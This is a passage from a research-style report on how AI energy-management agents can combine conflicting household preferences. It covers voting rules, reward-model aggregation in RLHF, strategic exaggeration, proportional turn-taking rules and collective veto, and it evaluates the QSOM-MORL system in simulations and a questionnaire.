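| In every ten evenings, A on three, B on four and C on three | 50% | 52% | 50% |

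The mixed policy is close to the one the max-quantile rule would choose. No group rates it far below 50%, whereas every other policy gets a rating of 30% or lower from at least one group. Alamdari and colleagues prove that there is always a policy that everyone rates at 37% or higher, however many people there are.

The *proportional veto core*, a rule adapted for choosing among policies, protects groups. A group that makes up 40% of the people can veto 40% of the policies. To find an acceptable policy, the algorithm lets each of n people in turn strike out the remaining policies they like least, up to roughly 1/n of the original total.

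In their main experiment, an inspector could monitor only one of five warehouses at a time. Simulated people cared about different warehouses and had rewards on different scales. The table shows the results when each of five people cared about one warehouse. A Gini index of 0 means everyone does equally well. Nash welfare here is the geometric mean of people's results, so higher is better.

| Rule | Gini index | Nash welfare |
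|---|---|---|
| Sum of rewards | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Worst-off | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Borda count | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| Max-quantile | 0.02 | 0.54 |

The sum of rewards did badly because it almost ignored one person. With ten people who each cared about a random set of warehouses, the max-quantile rule gave the most equal results, and the Borda count had slightly higher Nash welfare.

The comparison favours the rules based on ratings, because the researchers varied the scales at random and measured results after removing those differences. This is fair if the scales are meaningless, but if they reflect how much people suffer, ignoring them can do harm. On the nine households' original scores, the mixed policy gives an average of 5.1, while always choosing C gives 7.1. The lowest score is almost the same, at 4.2 under the mixed policy and 4 under C. The max-quantile rule would thus deny the colder households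 a large benefit to equalise ratings.

People can also differ in how much they care about the future. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) studies an agent that maximises the sum of several people's rewards, discounting each person's future rewards at that person's own rate. Suppose Anna's discount factor is 0.9 and Ben's is 0.5. Their present rewards count equally, but rewards five steps ahead are weighted 0.59 for her and 0.03 for him. A plan that maximises this sum will serve Ben first and increasingly favour Anna later, even if neither changes their mind. Both may accept this shift, but a designer who sees only the total could easily miss it.

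### Rules that nobody chose

Developers already combine many people's preferences when they train language models. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of responses, and developers use these comparisons to train a reward model that scores responses. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. The reward model usually follows the Bradley-Terry formula, which assumes that each response has one score shared by everyone.

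Halpern and colleagues explain that this procedure amounts to a Borda count. If there are unlimited comparisons and each response can have its own score, the reward model ranks responses by how often people prefer them to a randomly drawn alternative. If developers first replace each split vote with the majority's answer, the result is Copeland's rule. So developers who think they are only estimating quality have also chosen a voting rule. A household agent that pooled Anna's and Ben's comparisons in one Bradley-Terry model would be applying a voting rule too.

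Near-duplicates are a particular problem here because a language model can express the same answer in many ways. One remedy is to give less weight to responses that resemble many others, but this requires deciding what counts as resemblance.

Real reward models also cannot give every response a separate score, because they have to generalise to new ones. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a model which scores responses by weighted features can violate unanimity, ranking one response above another that everyone prefers, because a single set of weights has to fit all the comparisons at once. Noothigattu and colleagues' method avoids this failure if its model of each voter is right, because when every voter's weights favour one option over another, the average weights do too.

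Comparisons also leave out how strongly people feel. If each person compares only one pair, an indifferent population can give the same results as one split between two passionate camps. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to tell such populations apart, so asking each person a second question may be more useful than recruiting more people.

When majority preferences form a circle, some newer methods choose a lottery instead of a single winner. A *maximal lottery* is a set of probabilities that no other lottery beats in an average majority comparison. For the three households whose preferences form a circle, each response gets a probability of one third. For the nine households, B gets a probability of 1 because it beats both alternatives. *Nash learning from human feedback* trains a language model towards this kind of solution without giving each response a single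 score. Halpern and colleagues report that this method has the best possible worst-case guarantee on average utility, up to small terms, among methods that see only anonymous comparisons of this type. A household agent could use such a lottery by taking turns over many evenings, though a household that loses heat on the coldest night might not consider it fair.

People who disagree about a decision might still agree on part of the answer before they vote. George and Ozaki (2025), in *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements*, look for statements that follow from what one person has said and do not contradict any single statement by the others. In their example, one person would rather save one adult and four children than two adults, three children and three dogs, and another prefers the reverse. The second person may have chosen that way because of the dogs, so both could accept that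 saving one adult and four children is at least as good as saving two adults and three children.

George and Ozaki prove that such a middle ground may not exist, or that there may be several incompatible ones. A middle ground may also be too weak to settle the decision. But if the nine households agreed that no home should fall below 16 degrees, the agent could discard every policy that breaks this limit and apply a voting rule to the rest.

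## Who loses when preferences are combined, and who chooses the rule?

Suppose ten households share an energy supply. Seven care only about affordability and three only about equity. If the agent averages their weights, as Noothigattu and colleagues proposed for self-driving cars, it gives affordability a weight of 0.7 and equity 0.3. The three households would then get their way in about 26% of disputes, rather than the 30% they might expect.

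Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, explain this shortfall with a simple model. A population consists of a majority and a minority, and everyone within a group has the same weights. Think of each list of weights as an arrow of length 1, so that nobody gains influence by reporting larger numbers. If the options that people compare differ in every direction equally often, the minority wins this share of the disputes:

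minority's share = angle between the average and the majority's arrow / angle between the two groups' arrows

In the example, the two groups' arrows are 90° apart and the average is 23° from the majority's arrow, so the formula gives 23/90, or 26%. The table applies it to other cases.

| Share of all comparisons on which the groups disagree | Minority of 20% wins | Minority of 30% wins | Minority of 40% wins |
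|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 18% | 28% | 39% |
| One half | 16% | 26% | 37% |
| Two thirds | 12% | 21% | 34% |
| Five sixths | 6% | 13% | 26% |

Averaging preferences hurts a minority most when it disagrees most with the majority. Opposing weights cancel out, leaving mostly the majority's surplus weight. A minority that largely agrees with the majority wins nearly its fair share of their few disputes, while one with very different needs loses almost all of its disputes.

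These exact percentages would not hold in a real neighbourhood, because groups are less uniform and evenings do not vary equally in every direction. Feffer and colleagues say the problem persists when people within a group differ, but they analyse only the uniform case.

### What exaggeration adds

The seven households can do even better by lying. If they claim a weight of 0.90 for affordability and −0.43 for equity, as though they wanted an unfair result, the average becomes 0.63 for affordability and 0 for equity. The agent then ignores equity, and the other three households win no disputes.

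Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can cancel the minority's influence in this way, whatever the minority reports. So if the reports settle at a point where neither group gains by changing its own, the majority wins every dispute. Such a point may not exist if the groups are close in size and disagree on most comparisons. With a 30% minority, there is no such point once the groups disagree on about 86% of comparisons.

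To exaggerate this precisely, people need to know the size of each group and the direction of the average. They also need to report weights directly, whereas Noothigattu and colleagues inferred weights from choices. The result is better evidence that averaging rewards lying than that households would exaggerate so precisely.

People can also exaggerate more crudely, which takes no special knowledge. Suppose five residents of a shared house want 18, 19, 20, 21 and 24 degrees, and the agent sets the heating to the mean, 20.4. If the resident who wants 24 reports 30, the mean rises to 21.6. Reporting 42 would raise it to 24. The resident who wants 18 can counter the report of 30 by reporting 0, which brings the mean down to 18. The agent could reject absurd numbers, but residents who dislike the result would still have a reason to report the most extreme number it allows.

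The median of the honest reports is 20, and it stays at 20 whether the last resident reports 24, 30 or 42. She can change it only by reporting less than 20, which lowers it and leaves her colder. Residents who conspire cannot all gain either. To raise the median, someone who wants 20 degrees or less would have to report more than 20 and would end up further from their ideal.

This protection depends on several conditions:

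- The options lie along a single line, as temperatures do.
- Each person has one ideal point and likes options less the further they are from it on either side.
- The number of people is odd, or the agent has settled in advance which of the two middle reports counts.
- The agent uses the reports for nothing else, such as dividing the bill.

The second condition can fail even for temperature. Suppose the resident who wants 24 degrees has a sick baby and thinks heating to any lower temperature is a waste of money. If she can't have 24, she prefers 19 to 20 because it is cheaper, and she can get 19 by reporting 17.

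Choices that involve several values do not lie on one line, but the agent could take the median weight for each value separately. According to work that Feffer and colleagues cite, no individual can then gain by lying, but a group can. Another way to generalise the median is the geometric median, which picks the list of weights with the smallest total distance to everyone's lists. Even an individual can sometimes manipulate it.

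A median also doesn't protect minorities. If three residents want 18 degrees and two want 24, the median is 18, while the mean is 20.4. In the two-group model, taking the median weight for each value lets the majority win every dispute, even if everyone is honest. A designer who replaces the mean with the median to prevent exaggeration may therefore leave the minority worse off.

*Random dictatorship* avoids both problems. The agent picks one person at random and does what that person wants. Nobody gains by lying, because a false report matters only if the agent picks the liar, who then gets the wrong result. On average, a minority of 30% wins 30% of disputes. But critics cited by Feffer and colleagues say it leaves too much to chance, especially for major decisions, and ignores everyone except the person picked. It also misses compromises. The five residents would get 18 or 24 degrees on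 about two evenings in five, although 20 might suit most of them.

### Taking turns

A household makes the same kind of decision many times, so it can give a minority its share without a lottery. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2024), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, study rules for doing this. In each round, everyone says which options they approve. A group that makes up 40% of the voters and whose members agree in every round should get its way in at least 40% of rounds, rounded down. If its members agree in only half the rounds, the group should get its way half as often.

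One of the rules, *Sequential Phragmén*, adapts a method that Phragmén proposed in 1894 for electing members of the Swedish parliament. Each decision creates a load of 1, which the rule divides among people who approve the decision. People who have often got their way carry heavy loads, and this counts against the options they support. For each option c, the rule computes

s(c) = minimum over groups S of c's supporters of (total load already on S + 1) / number of people in S

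and picks the option with the lowest score. Everyone in the group S that gives this minimum then has a load equal to the score. The minimum lets the rule leave out supporters whose loads are already high.

Suppose three of the five residents want 18 degrees and two want 22. On Thursday, the agent also proposes 20 degrees, which both residents who want 22 and one who wants 18 would accept.

| Evening | Score for 18 | Score for 20 | Score for 22 | Decision |
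|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.33 | – | 0.50 | 18 |
| Tuesday | 0.67 | – | 0.50 | 22 |
| Wednesday | 0.67 | – | 1.00 | 18 |
| Thursday | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 20 |
| Friday | 1.07 | – | 1.39 | 18 |

On Monday, 18 degrees wins because three people can share the load, leaving each with 0.33. Choosing 18 again on Tuesday would raise each of their loads to 0.67, while choosing 22 gives the two residents who prefer it a load of 0.50 each, so 22 wins. Over the week, those two residents approve two of the five decisions. If the agent had picked the most popular option every evening, they would have approved one decision if Thursday's tie had gone their way, and none otherwise.

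Sequential Phragmén suits a household agent because it needs no information about future evenings. Its guarantee is limited, though, because it counts a group as satisfied whenever at least one member approves the decision, and that member can differ from round to round. Chandak and colleagues give an example in which six of ten voters agree on an option in each of ten rounds, yet each of the six approves only five of the ten decisions.

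They also study two rules with stronger guarantees for groups that agree in every round. The *Method of Equal Shares* gives everyone the same budget to spend on decisions they approve, but the number of rounds must be known in advance. If the three residents who want 18 and the two who want 22 disagree on all five evenings, the majority gets its choice on the first three evenings and the minority on the last two. The totals are fair, but the minority has to wait, and if its members go away on Thursday, they get nothing.

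*Proportional Approval Voting* gives each person a score of 1 for the first decision they approve, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, and picks the sequence of decisions with the highest total. For the same five evenings, the total is 6.85 if the majority always wins, 8.25 if the minority gets one evening, 8.5 if it gets two and 8.17 if it gets three, so the rule gives the minority two. It has the strongest guarantees of the three rules but needs everyone's preferences for all rounds at the start.

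Chandak and colleagues tested the rules on ballots from American elections, which contain votes on many offices and proposals at once. Proportional Approval Voting spread satisfaction more evenly than choosing the most popular option on each question, with almost no drop in the average. They also used the Moral Machine data to train a model of moral preferences for each of 197 countries, then had the models vote on 100 dilemmas chosen for high disagreement. The proportional rules again gave more equal results than picking the most popular option. The gain would be smaller on ordinary dilemmas, where the countries disagree less.

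These rules count every decision equally, however much it matters. The two residents could get 22 degrees on mild evenings and 18 during a hard frost. A designer could give important evenings more weight, but residents would then have a reason to exaggerate how much an evening matters to them.

A resident can gain by lying even without such weights, and Chandak and colleagues report that no proportional rule for this problem can prevent it. Suppose all five residents start with loads of zero and would approve 20 degrees on Saturday. If one of them pretends to approve only 25 degrees, 20 still wins, but her load stays at 0 while the others' loads rise to 0.25. On Sunday, she disagrees with one other resident about the bathroom heater, and nobody else has a view. Her option wins with the lower score, 1 against his 1.25. If she had been honest on Saturday, the two options would have tied at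 1.2.

### Learning several value systems

Another response to disagreement is to use more than one set of weights. The algorithm in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* sorts people into groups and learns separate weights and a separate policy for each group. It assumes that people roughly agree on what each value means and differ only in how much it matters to them.

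People compare pairs of trajectories, saying which one serves each value better and which they prefer overall. The algorithm assigns each person to the group whose weights best fit their answers, then adjusts the weights and the shared reward for each value to improve the fit. It repeats these steps as it learns the policies, and people answer new questions about the behaviour those policies produce.

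The researchers tested the algorithm on simulated people. In a firefighting task, 15 people held five different value systems, and the algorithm found four or five groups. The groups' weights matched 97% of the people's preferences on new comparisons, against 92% for an earlier method. In a driving task with 28 people and 14 value systems, it found four to six groups and matched 91%, against 89%. The groups' policies were less exact. In the firefighting task, fewer than half were on the true Pareto front, though most came close.

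As with LEMUR, people who share one energy supply would still need a rule for choosing between the policies, but the agent could at least identify which groups disagree and how large they are.

The algorithm could also put a household with unusual values in the nearest group, even if that group's weights fit it poorly. Its measure of fit is an average over people, so if a group's weights get one household in 100 wrong half the time, the average falls by only half a percentage point. Neighbours may also disagree about what a value means. If some think equity requires equal amounts of energy and others think it requires equally warm homes, a single reward for equity misrepresents one side, whatever weights people give it.

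### Where does the group draw the line?

People who cannot agree on the best option may still agree on which options are unacceptable. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies *collective consent*, in which a group decides which options to permit and leaves the choice among them for later. Each person rates the options and marks the ones they find acceptable. The group may permit all, some or none of the options.

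They give three reasons to block an option: too few people accept it, it comes at the disproportionate expense of a minority, or a clearly better option exists. Their *Approval-Weighted Veto Core* covers the first two. A group S can block an option c if nobody in S accepts c and

number of people in S / number of people who accept c > 1 − share of options that everyone in S prefers to c

Suppose ten households are choosing among ten ways of handling a shortage, and one option is to cut power to electric heaters at night. Seven households accept it. The other three object and agree that six of the other options are better. The ratio of objectors to accepters is 3/7, or about 0.43. That is more than 0.4, the share of the ten options that the three don't agree are better, so they can block the power cut. Two objecting households would need to agree that at least eight options were better, and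 a single household could block only the option it liked least. If more than half the households reject an option, they can always block it.

For the third reason, Dong and colleagues apply a further filter based on pairwise majority comparisons. If at least one option is acceptable to everyone, the filter removes every option that somebody rejects.

They tested these rules on five datasets, including 319 cases in which people judged AI-written answers to ethical prompts and 60 cases built from a survey about kidney patients. In 50 of the 319 cases and 37 of the 60, majority acceptance alone permitted at least one option that a minority could have blocked under a strictly proportional veto. In 52 of the 319 and all 60, the proportional veto alone permitted options that fewer than half of the people accepted. The Approval-Weighted Veto Core did neither, as their theorems guarantee. The experiment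 adds evidence that the simpler rules fail on realistic preferences, not only in contrived examples.

One use they mention is deciding which actions an autonomous energy grid may take without human approval. The households could list these actions in October. During a shortage, the agent could take listed actions on its own and defer to people if no listed action were feasible. This extends Anna's ethical thresholds to a neighbourhood, but her neighbours can now block an action that she would accept.

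Dong and colleagues assume that people answer truthfully, and leave open how well their rules work when people lie. For example, a household might claim that an option is unacceptable only because it prefers another.

The veto also depends on who writes the list of options. If the grid operator adds five options that everyone considers worse than the heater cut, the three households prefer only six of the 15 options to the cut. The right side of the inequality rises to 0.6, so the households can no longer block the cut.

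### Who may choose the rule?

Each of these procedures favours some people over others, so choosing one is a value-laden decision. If the people affected disagree about which procedure to use, they need another procedure to decide, and they may disagree about that one too.

Voting on which rule to use may help little, as the nine households from the earlier example show. Plurality led to option A, pairwise majority to B and the average score to C. Suppose the households judge these three rules by the option each would pick tonight. Four then want plurality, three want the average score and two want pairwise majority. Whichever of the three rules they use to choose among them, that same rule wins, so whoever chooses the method for this vote has already decided the result.

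The households could avoid some of this by choosing the rule in October, before they know which shortages will occur. A household that expects to be in the majority on some evenings and the minority on others has reason to want a rule that is fair to both. But a frail resident who always needs more heat already knows which side she will be on, and so do her neighbours. Choosing the rule early therefore does less to protect a permanent minority, which needs protection most.

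The manufacturer could choose the rule for everyone. It has the expertise and no stake in which household is warmest, but it does not live with the results, and the residents would struggle to contest its choice. If each agent's owner chose, Ben could impose his preference on the neighbours by picking a rule that suited him, and then truthfully say that the agent had followed the rule.

The agent could also end up choosing the rule without anyone intending it. A language-model assistant told only to "find a temperature that works for everyone" must still turn the residents' answers into a number, whether by taking the mean, the median or something else. The residents would see a reasonable-looking temperature and might never learn that the assistant had chosen a rule.

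Training can also hide a rule for combining preferences. In the Moral Machine experiment, Chandak and colleagues also trained one model on an equal number of answers from every country. In 84% of rounds, the model's decision matched the most popular option, though nobody had told it to side with the largest bloc. A designer might instead expect such a model to blend the countries' views in proportion.

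The people who bear the consequences have the best claim to choose the rule. They need some way to choose it, and in practice they avoid an endless regress of rules for choosing rules by using a procedure they already accept for other shared matters, such as a residents' association meeting. That gives the rule some legitimacy but does not prove it fair, since an association that decides by majority can adopt a rule that always favours the majority.

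A veto over rules would give minorities some protection. If ten households applied the Approval-Weighted Veto Core to three possible rules, a united group of three could block the one it liked least, provided the other seven accepted it, but a group of two could not. Smaller minorities would need a guarantee that no vote can remove, such as a minimum temperature for every home.

Feffer and colleagues argue that better voting mechanisms alone cannot reconcile conflicting values and that people also need ways to debate those values. At a meeting, the three households might explain that they want equity because one of them has a newborn, and the others might then agree to protect that home without changing anyone's weights.

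An agent should defer to this group on the choice of rule. The usual objections to asking are weak here, because the question arises rarely, nobody has to answer within seconds, and one answer covers a whole winter. If a wrong choice on one evening is four times as bad as asking one household, and the answer applies to 100 evenings, then asking all nine households is worthwhile unless the agent is at least 97.75% sure of the right rule. Even this calculation overstates the case for letting the agent choose, because it assumes that a right rule exists for it to predict. When the households want different rules, there is no single preference to predict, and the reason to defer is their right to decide.

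Until they decide, the agent still has to run the heating. It could calculate which action follows from each of several common rules and take that action if it is the same for all of them, since the choice between those rules would then make no difference that evening. If the actions differ, it could take the one that is easiest to reverse and tell the households which rules would have led to a different one.

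For this check, the agent must keep a separate model of each household, because the standard voting rules agree when applied to an averaged model, by Noothigattu and colleagues' theorem. The rules may also agree on overruling the same three households every night. The agent should therefore record which households lose each time, and ask the neighbourhood to reconsider if the same ones keep losing.

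## How well have these designs worked in energy management?

QSOM-MORL detects dilemmas, asks its user about them and reuses the answers. Evidence on how well this works comes from simulations of a neighbourhood, one person's use of the prototype, and a questionnaire. Researchers have also tested other energy systems with recorded behaviour, grid operators and city residents.

### The simulated neighbourhood

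Each agent in the simulator manages one building. *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin, 2023) divides the eleven numbers that an agent observes into three private ones, such as its battery charge, and eight shared by all agents, such as the energy available in the neighbourhood. Anna can therefore limit an answer to evenings when the whole neighbourhood is short of energy, but not to evenings when the family next door is short. The neighbourhood's own power comes from a hydropower plant, which pollutes less than the national grid.

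For the practice run in *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences*, Chaput put 31 learning agents into one neighbourhood. Five practised, one for each exploration profile. The other 26 managed 20 households, five offices and a school, and used the older QSOM algorithm to learn from a single score. The practising agents had to share energy with other agents that were also changing their behaviour, which is more realistic than practising alone. But Chaput ran this simulation only once, so the results may be partly due to chance.

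EthicalSmartGrid is the public version of the simulator. Its developers call it simplified and "not developed to the point of a realistic simulator". It can still create conflicts between warmth, cost and fairness, which is its purpose. Its scores don't predict how warm a real house would be or what its owner would pay.

### Twenty random sets of weights

Chaput and colleagues first checked whether the practice phase finds actions that suit different people. They gave each of 20 agents a random set of weights for the four values. For 10,000 steps, each agent took whichever action had the highest weighted Q-value. Its score on each value was its average reward for that value, from 0 to 1. The agents used weights only for this check, which left out thresholds, contexts and questions.

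The scores show trade-offs. One agent scored about 0.8 on well-being and affordability, among the highest results, but only about 0.4 on equity, the lowest. Chaput and colleagues write that every agent came close to a perfect score on at least one value, but that describes this agent only loosely.

All 20 agents scored around 0.2 on environmental sustainability. Indifference to the environment is unlikely to explain this. The method of drawing weights gives any one value more than half of the total weight one time in eight, so two or three of the agents probably weighted the environment above everything else combined. Either the agents did not find the cleaner actions during practice, or the simulated neighbourhood did not allow much higher scores. Chaput and colleagues suspect that the agents could have explored better. Having an agent practise on this value alone would help to show which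 explanation is right.

If the agent usually achieves only 0.2, even Anna's threshold of 0.5 for this value would make nearly every step a dilemma.

Chaput and colleagues also report the *hypervolume*, a common measure of how good and how varied a set of compromises is. With two values, a policy that scores (0.8, 0.4) covers a rectangle of area 0.32, which contains every pair of scores that is no higher on either value. A second policy that scores (0.4, 0.8) covers another 0.32, but the rectangles overlap by 0.16, so together they cover 0.48. With four values, each policy's volume is the product of four scores, and the highest possible hypervolume is 1.

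The 20 agents had a hypervolume of 0.103, about the same as a single policy that scored 0.57 on every value. The figure is low mostly because the environmental scores are low. If none of them is much above 0.2, the hypervolume can't be much above 0.2 either. One policy that scored 0.2 on the environment and 0.8 on the other three values would cover 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.102.

The other measure, *sparsity*, is the average squared gap between neighbouring policies' scores, added up over the values. Here it was 0.023, which Chaput and colleagues take to mean that the range of compromises has no gaps. This is too strong, because the average can be small even if one gap is wide. If all 20 policies count, a gap of 0.6 on one value adds only 0.36/19 = 0.019 to sparsity. Chaput and colleagues advise caution with both measures, since the results depend heavily on which weights they happened to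 draw.

### One user and 42 questions

When Chaput tried the prototype himself, the agent asked 42 questions over 10,000 steps, most of them in the first 50 steps. If a step is an hour, a user would get most of the questions in the first two days and the rest over nearly 14 months.

The context from his first answer covered only a single step, because most observations at the start of a simulation are at default values that never occur again. His second answer covered about 400 dilemmas and his third about 800. On average, an answer covered 238 dilemmas.

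Chaput calls the trial a kind of worst case because every step was a dilemma under his thresholds. Lower thresholds would have produced fewer dilemmas and fewer questions, but the number of questions might not have fallen by much. If nine out of ten dilemmas became routine decisions, a context that covered 238 dilemmas would still cover about 24, and the agent would still have to ask about them once.

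In another respect, the trial was close to a best case. Chaput designed the system, so he knew what each slider did and which of the eleven observations mattered, and he could set his contexts accordingly. Someone who doesn't know this may set the ranges too narrowly and get many more questions. Even 42 questions are a lot of work, because each one comes with a lower and an upper bound for eleven observations, or 924 bounds in total.

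The number of questions an agent asks is also a poor measure of whether it did what its user wanted. A user who left every slider at its full range would answer only one question. That would count as a perfect result, even if the agent then bought expensive power all summer because of an answer the user gave on one cold January evening.

People's answers are also less consistent than was assumed in the trial. When hard questions about kidney patients were repeated, participants gave their less common answer about 14% of the time. If Chaput were equally inconsistent, he would have chosen an action he would usually reject in about six of his 42 contexts, and the agent would repeat those actions about 1,400 times. To check for this, a researcher could show the user a random sample of the steps that the agent decided from memory and ask what they would have chosen.

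The filter worked as intended, cutting the 45 candidate actions to about four each time. But the trial did not test whether the best option for this user was still among them.

### Three users made of rules

Chaput could not recruit a panel of users for the thesis, so he planned to use three simulated users instead. Each follows a fixed rule when the agent presents a dilemma. The table applies these rules to the options for the January evening, using a minimum of 0.5 in both ecologists' rules.

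| Simulated user | Rule | Choice on the January evening |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible ecologist | Among the options with enough comfort, take the best for the environment; if there are none, take the most comfortable | Take the large share |
| Activist ecologist | Among the options that are good enough for the environment, take the most comfortable; if there are none, take the best for the environment | Take the large share |
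| Contextualized budget | By day, take the cheapest option; by night, take the most comfortable | Turn the heating down by day; large share or national grid, equally, by night |

The plan was sound because each rule gives a definite answer in every situation, so a program could have compared every action the agent repeated from memory with the action the rule would have picked. That would have measured how often a stored answer is wrong, which the trial with a single human user did not do. However, neither the chapter's results section nor the 2023 paper gives figures for these three users.

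A test with these rules would still have left out the conflict that makes the January evening hard, because none of them includes equity. Both ecologists take the large share, which leaves the neighbours without enough heat.

### What did respondents think?

The questionnaire that Chaput presented in March 2025 took respondents through the whole process of using the system. They read a description of the smart grid, set their thresholds, and chose how similar two actions had to be for the system to merge them. Then, for each of four situations, they rated the system's classification, picked an action, and defined a context.

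Respondents had trouble with the thresholds, which is the strongest practical evidence against asking users for them on the first day, before they have seen a concrete situation. Respondents also had a lot of explanation to read.

Chaput reports 75 answers in favour of treating the situation as a dilemma and 17 against, but not how many people gave them. Each respondent rated several situations, so the figures probably count ratings rather than people. If everyone rated all four situations and Chaput left no answers out, the 92 ratings came from 23 people.

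The 82% in favour would be less certain if each person tended to answer the same way every time. There would then be only 23 independent opinions, and the usual margin of error would be about 16 percentage points, double the 8 points expected from 92 independent ratings, though a majority would still be in favour.

It also matters how the 17 objections are spread across respondents, which the totals don't show. Four or five people may have objected almost every time, perhaps including the respondent who wanted the decision automated because he or she had other things to do. An agent could satisfy them with a switch that turns questions off. But the objections could also have come from 17 people who each disliked being asked about one of the four situations. A switch would not help them, because they would need an agent that is better at telling which decisions they care about.

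Some of those in favour gave reasons that have little to do with how well the agent chooses. One preferred to settle the dilemma personally because they did not trust an ethical evaluation by the system. Another said "it's not a dictatorship". These people might want to be asked even if the agent could predict their answers perfectly, as the argument from autonomy suggests. But Chaput concludes that designers should also provide for people who do not want to be involved.

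### Several users on one grid

None of these tests combined people's preferences. Each agent serves its own user, and the trial had only one user. The 20 agents with random weights had different preferences, but each followed its own list.

Agents that share a supply still affect one another, so a designer has to decide how much of the neighbourhood's result counts towards each agent's reward. Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin compare three methods. With a *global reward*, every agent receives the same score for the whole neighbourhood, so an agent that takes too much energy still does well if the others behave. With a *local reward*, an agent's score depends only on its own contribution, and it has no reason to leave anything for the neighbours. With a *difference reward*, the agent receives

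Dᵢ(z) = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ)

where G(z) is the neighbourhood's score, given the situation and everyone's actions, and G(z₋ᵢ) is the score if agent i had not acted. Suppose the neighbourhood scores 0.6 when Anna's agent takes the large share, and would have scored 0.8 if her agent had done nothing. Her agent's reward is −0.2, even if all the other agents behaved well.

A difference reward penalizes each agent for the harm it does, but someone still has to define G. If G is the average warmth of all homes, the agents will learn to let one house freeze when this makes the others a little warmer. Choosing G therefore raises the same problems as choosing a voting rule.

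In QSOM-MORL, the agents learn independently, and each gets its own rewards, which depend on the state of the whole neighbourhood. So Anna's agent can learn that the large share is unfair, but only her threshold limits how much unfairness it accepts.

The collective question has also come up outside the simulator. In *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026) convened a citizen jury of Brussels residents to discuss an AI system that would distribute electricity during brownouts, when there is not enough for everyone. Speculative fiction and generative AI tools helped the jurors imagine the system. The jury included people whom expert-led ethics tends to leave out and helped them make sense of the issue together.

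But Pop Stefanija and Heyman found that the process also narrowed the problem that jurors could pose, discouraged other ways of thinking about it, and risked producing the same generic principles that experts write. This is a serious drawback for a neighbourhood that wants a jury to choose its rule. Residents asked "How should the system share out the power?" may never get to ask why their street is short of power, or whether they want such a system at all. Someone would also have to translate the jury's recommendations into a formula before an agent could follow them.

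### What do people do with automated energy decisions?

If Anna turns the heating back up after the agent has turned it down, she has overridden the agent. Overrides are appealing as evidence because they come from people who live with the results, and a thermostat can count them. A high override rate suggests that the agent often chooses badly, or at least differently from how its users would.

A low override rate is harder to interpret. Anna may be satisfied, may not have noticed the change, or may have given up. Suppose a household overrides its agent on 2% of evenings, but disagrees with 15% of its choices when the agent asks on randomly chosen evenings. Counting overrides would then miss most of the disagreement. A field trial should therefore record overrides and also ask households about the agent's choices on randomly chosen evenings.

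Gupta, Bhambri and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning based approach for User-Centric Power Optimization*, used a substitute for overrides. They trained a controller on half-hourly power readings from real homes, in one case covering three years. The controller could change the modes of a furnace, a washing machine, a fridge, a heater and the kitchen lights. It aimed both to save power and to match what the residents had done. The substitute, called the *clash rate*, is the number of devices for which the controller's chosen mode differs from the recorded one. If the residents had the heater and the lights on and the controller would have turned only those two off, the clash rate for that step is 2.

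Gupta and colleagues report that controllers trained on both power use and satisfaction did better on the two combined than controllers trained on only one, and that data from other homes gave similar results. The data came from real households, unlike the data in QSOM-MORL's tests. But nobody in those homes lived with the controller, and the records show what people did, which is not always what they wanted. Gupta and colleagues blame wasted power partly on lights that people leave on in empty rooms. Turning those lights off would count as a clash with the record, even though it would please the residents. The clash rate also treats all devices alike, so a dark kitchen counts as much as a cold bedroom.

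*User experience evaluation of an AI-based decision-support tool* tested a tool that helps control-room operators manage congestion, which occurs when power lines cannot carry all the electricity people want to send through them. Everyone who uses the tool took part. They carried out set tasks and answered questionnaires on trust, acceptance, usability and workload, and the tool scored highly on almost all measures.

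The study included the whole user population, so the sample was certainly typical of these operators. It's much less clear what the result implies for Anna. Operators are trained, watch the grid as their job, and mostly agree on the goal of keeping the power flowing safely, while Anna has dinner to cook and her goals conflict. Research on automation bias also shows that high trust is good only if the advice deserves it. The study does show that testing an energy tool thoroughly with real users takes fairly little effort, and household agents could be tested this way too.

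Acceptance may be lower when the system imposes a loss. Choi and Kim (2026) propose an experiment on this in *Thin Rules, Thick Energy Realities*, but report no data yet. Participants would read about a household whose power is shut off remotely or restricted at peak times because a smart meter has flagged it as likely to fall behind on its bills. The descriptions would vary in whether a human, an algorithm or both made the decision, whether it allowed for exceptions such as a resident who relies on a medical device, what explanation the household received, and whether the household could appeal. They would also vary in how much they stressed the benefits for the climate or the hardship for the household.

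Varying these features separately would distinguish two objections that are often confused. People who object to an algorithm cutting off the heating may object to the algorithm itself, or only to having nobody to appeal to. If they object to the algorithm, the agent should leave the decision to a person. If they only want someone to appeal to, giving the neighbours a way to contest what the agent did might be enough. Choi and Kim expect that stories about climate benefits will sometimes not make up for a process that ignores people's circumstances.

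### Preferences that change over time

Acceler-AI, a French research project that runs from 2023 to 2027 and helped to fund the 2023 paper, has produced newer work on QSOM-MORL's weaknesses. The project aims for people and long-lived AI systems to develop the systems' ethics together as circumstances and moral expectations change. QSOM-MORL falls well short of this aim because the actions it offers do not change after practice.

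In *Utility-Based Soft Masking for Continual Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Deschamps, Chaput and colleagues (2026) study an agent whose user's preferences keep changing. They describe preferences with a *utility function* u, which turns a list of scores into one number and need not be a weighted sum. For example, it can express that Anna is satisfied only if well-being and equity both reach 0.4.

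With such preferences, it matters when the agent takes the average. Suppose the agent alternates between evenings that score (1, 0) on well-being and equity and evenings that score (0, 1). There are two ways to rate this policy, where G is the list of scores for one evening and E is the average over evenings:

u(E[G]) = u(0.5, 0.5) = 1

E[u(G)] = ½ u(1, 0) + ½ u(0, 1) = 0

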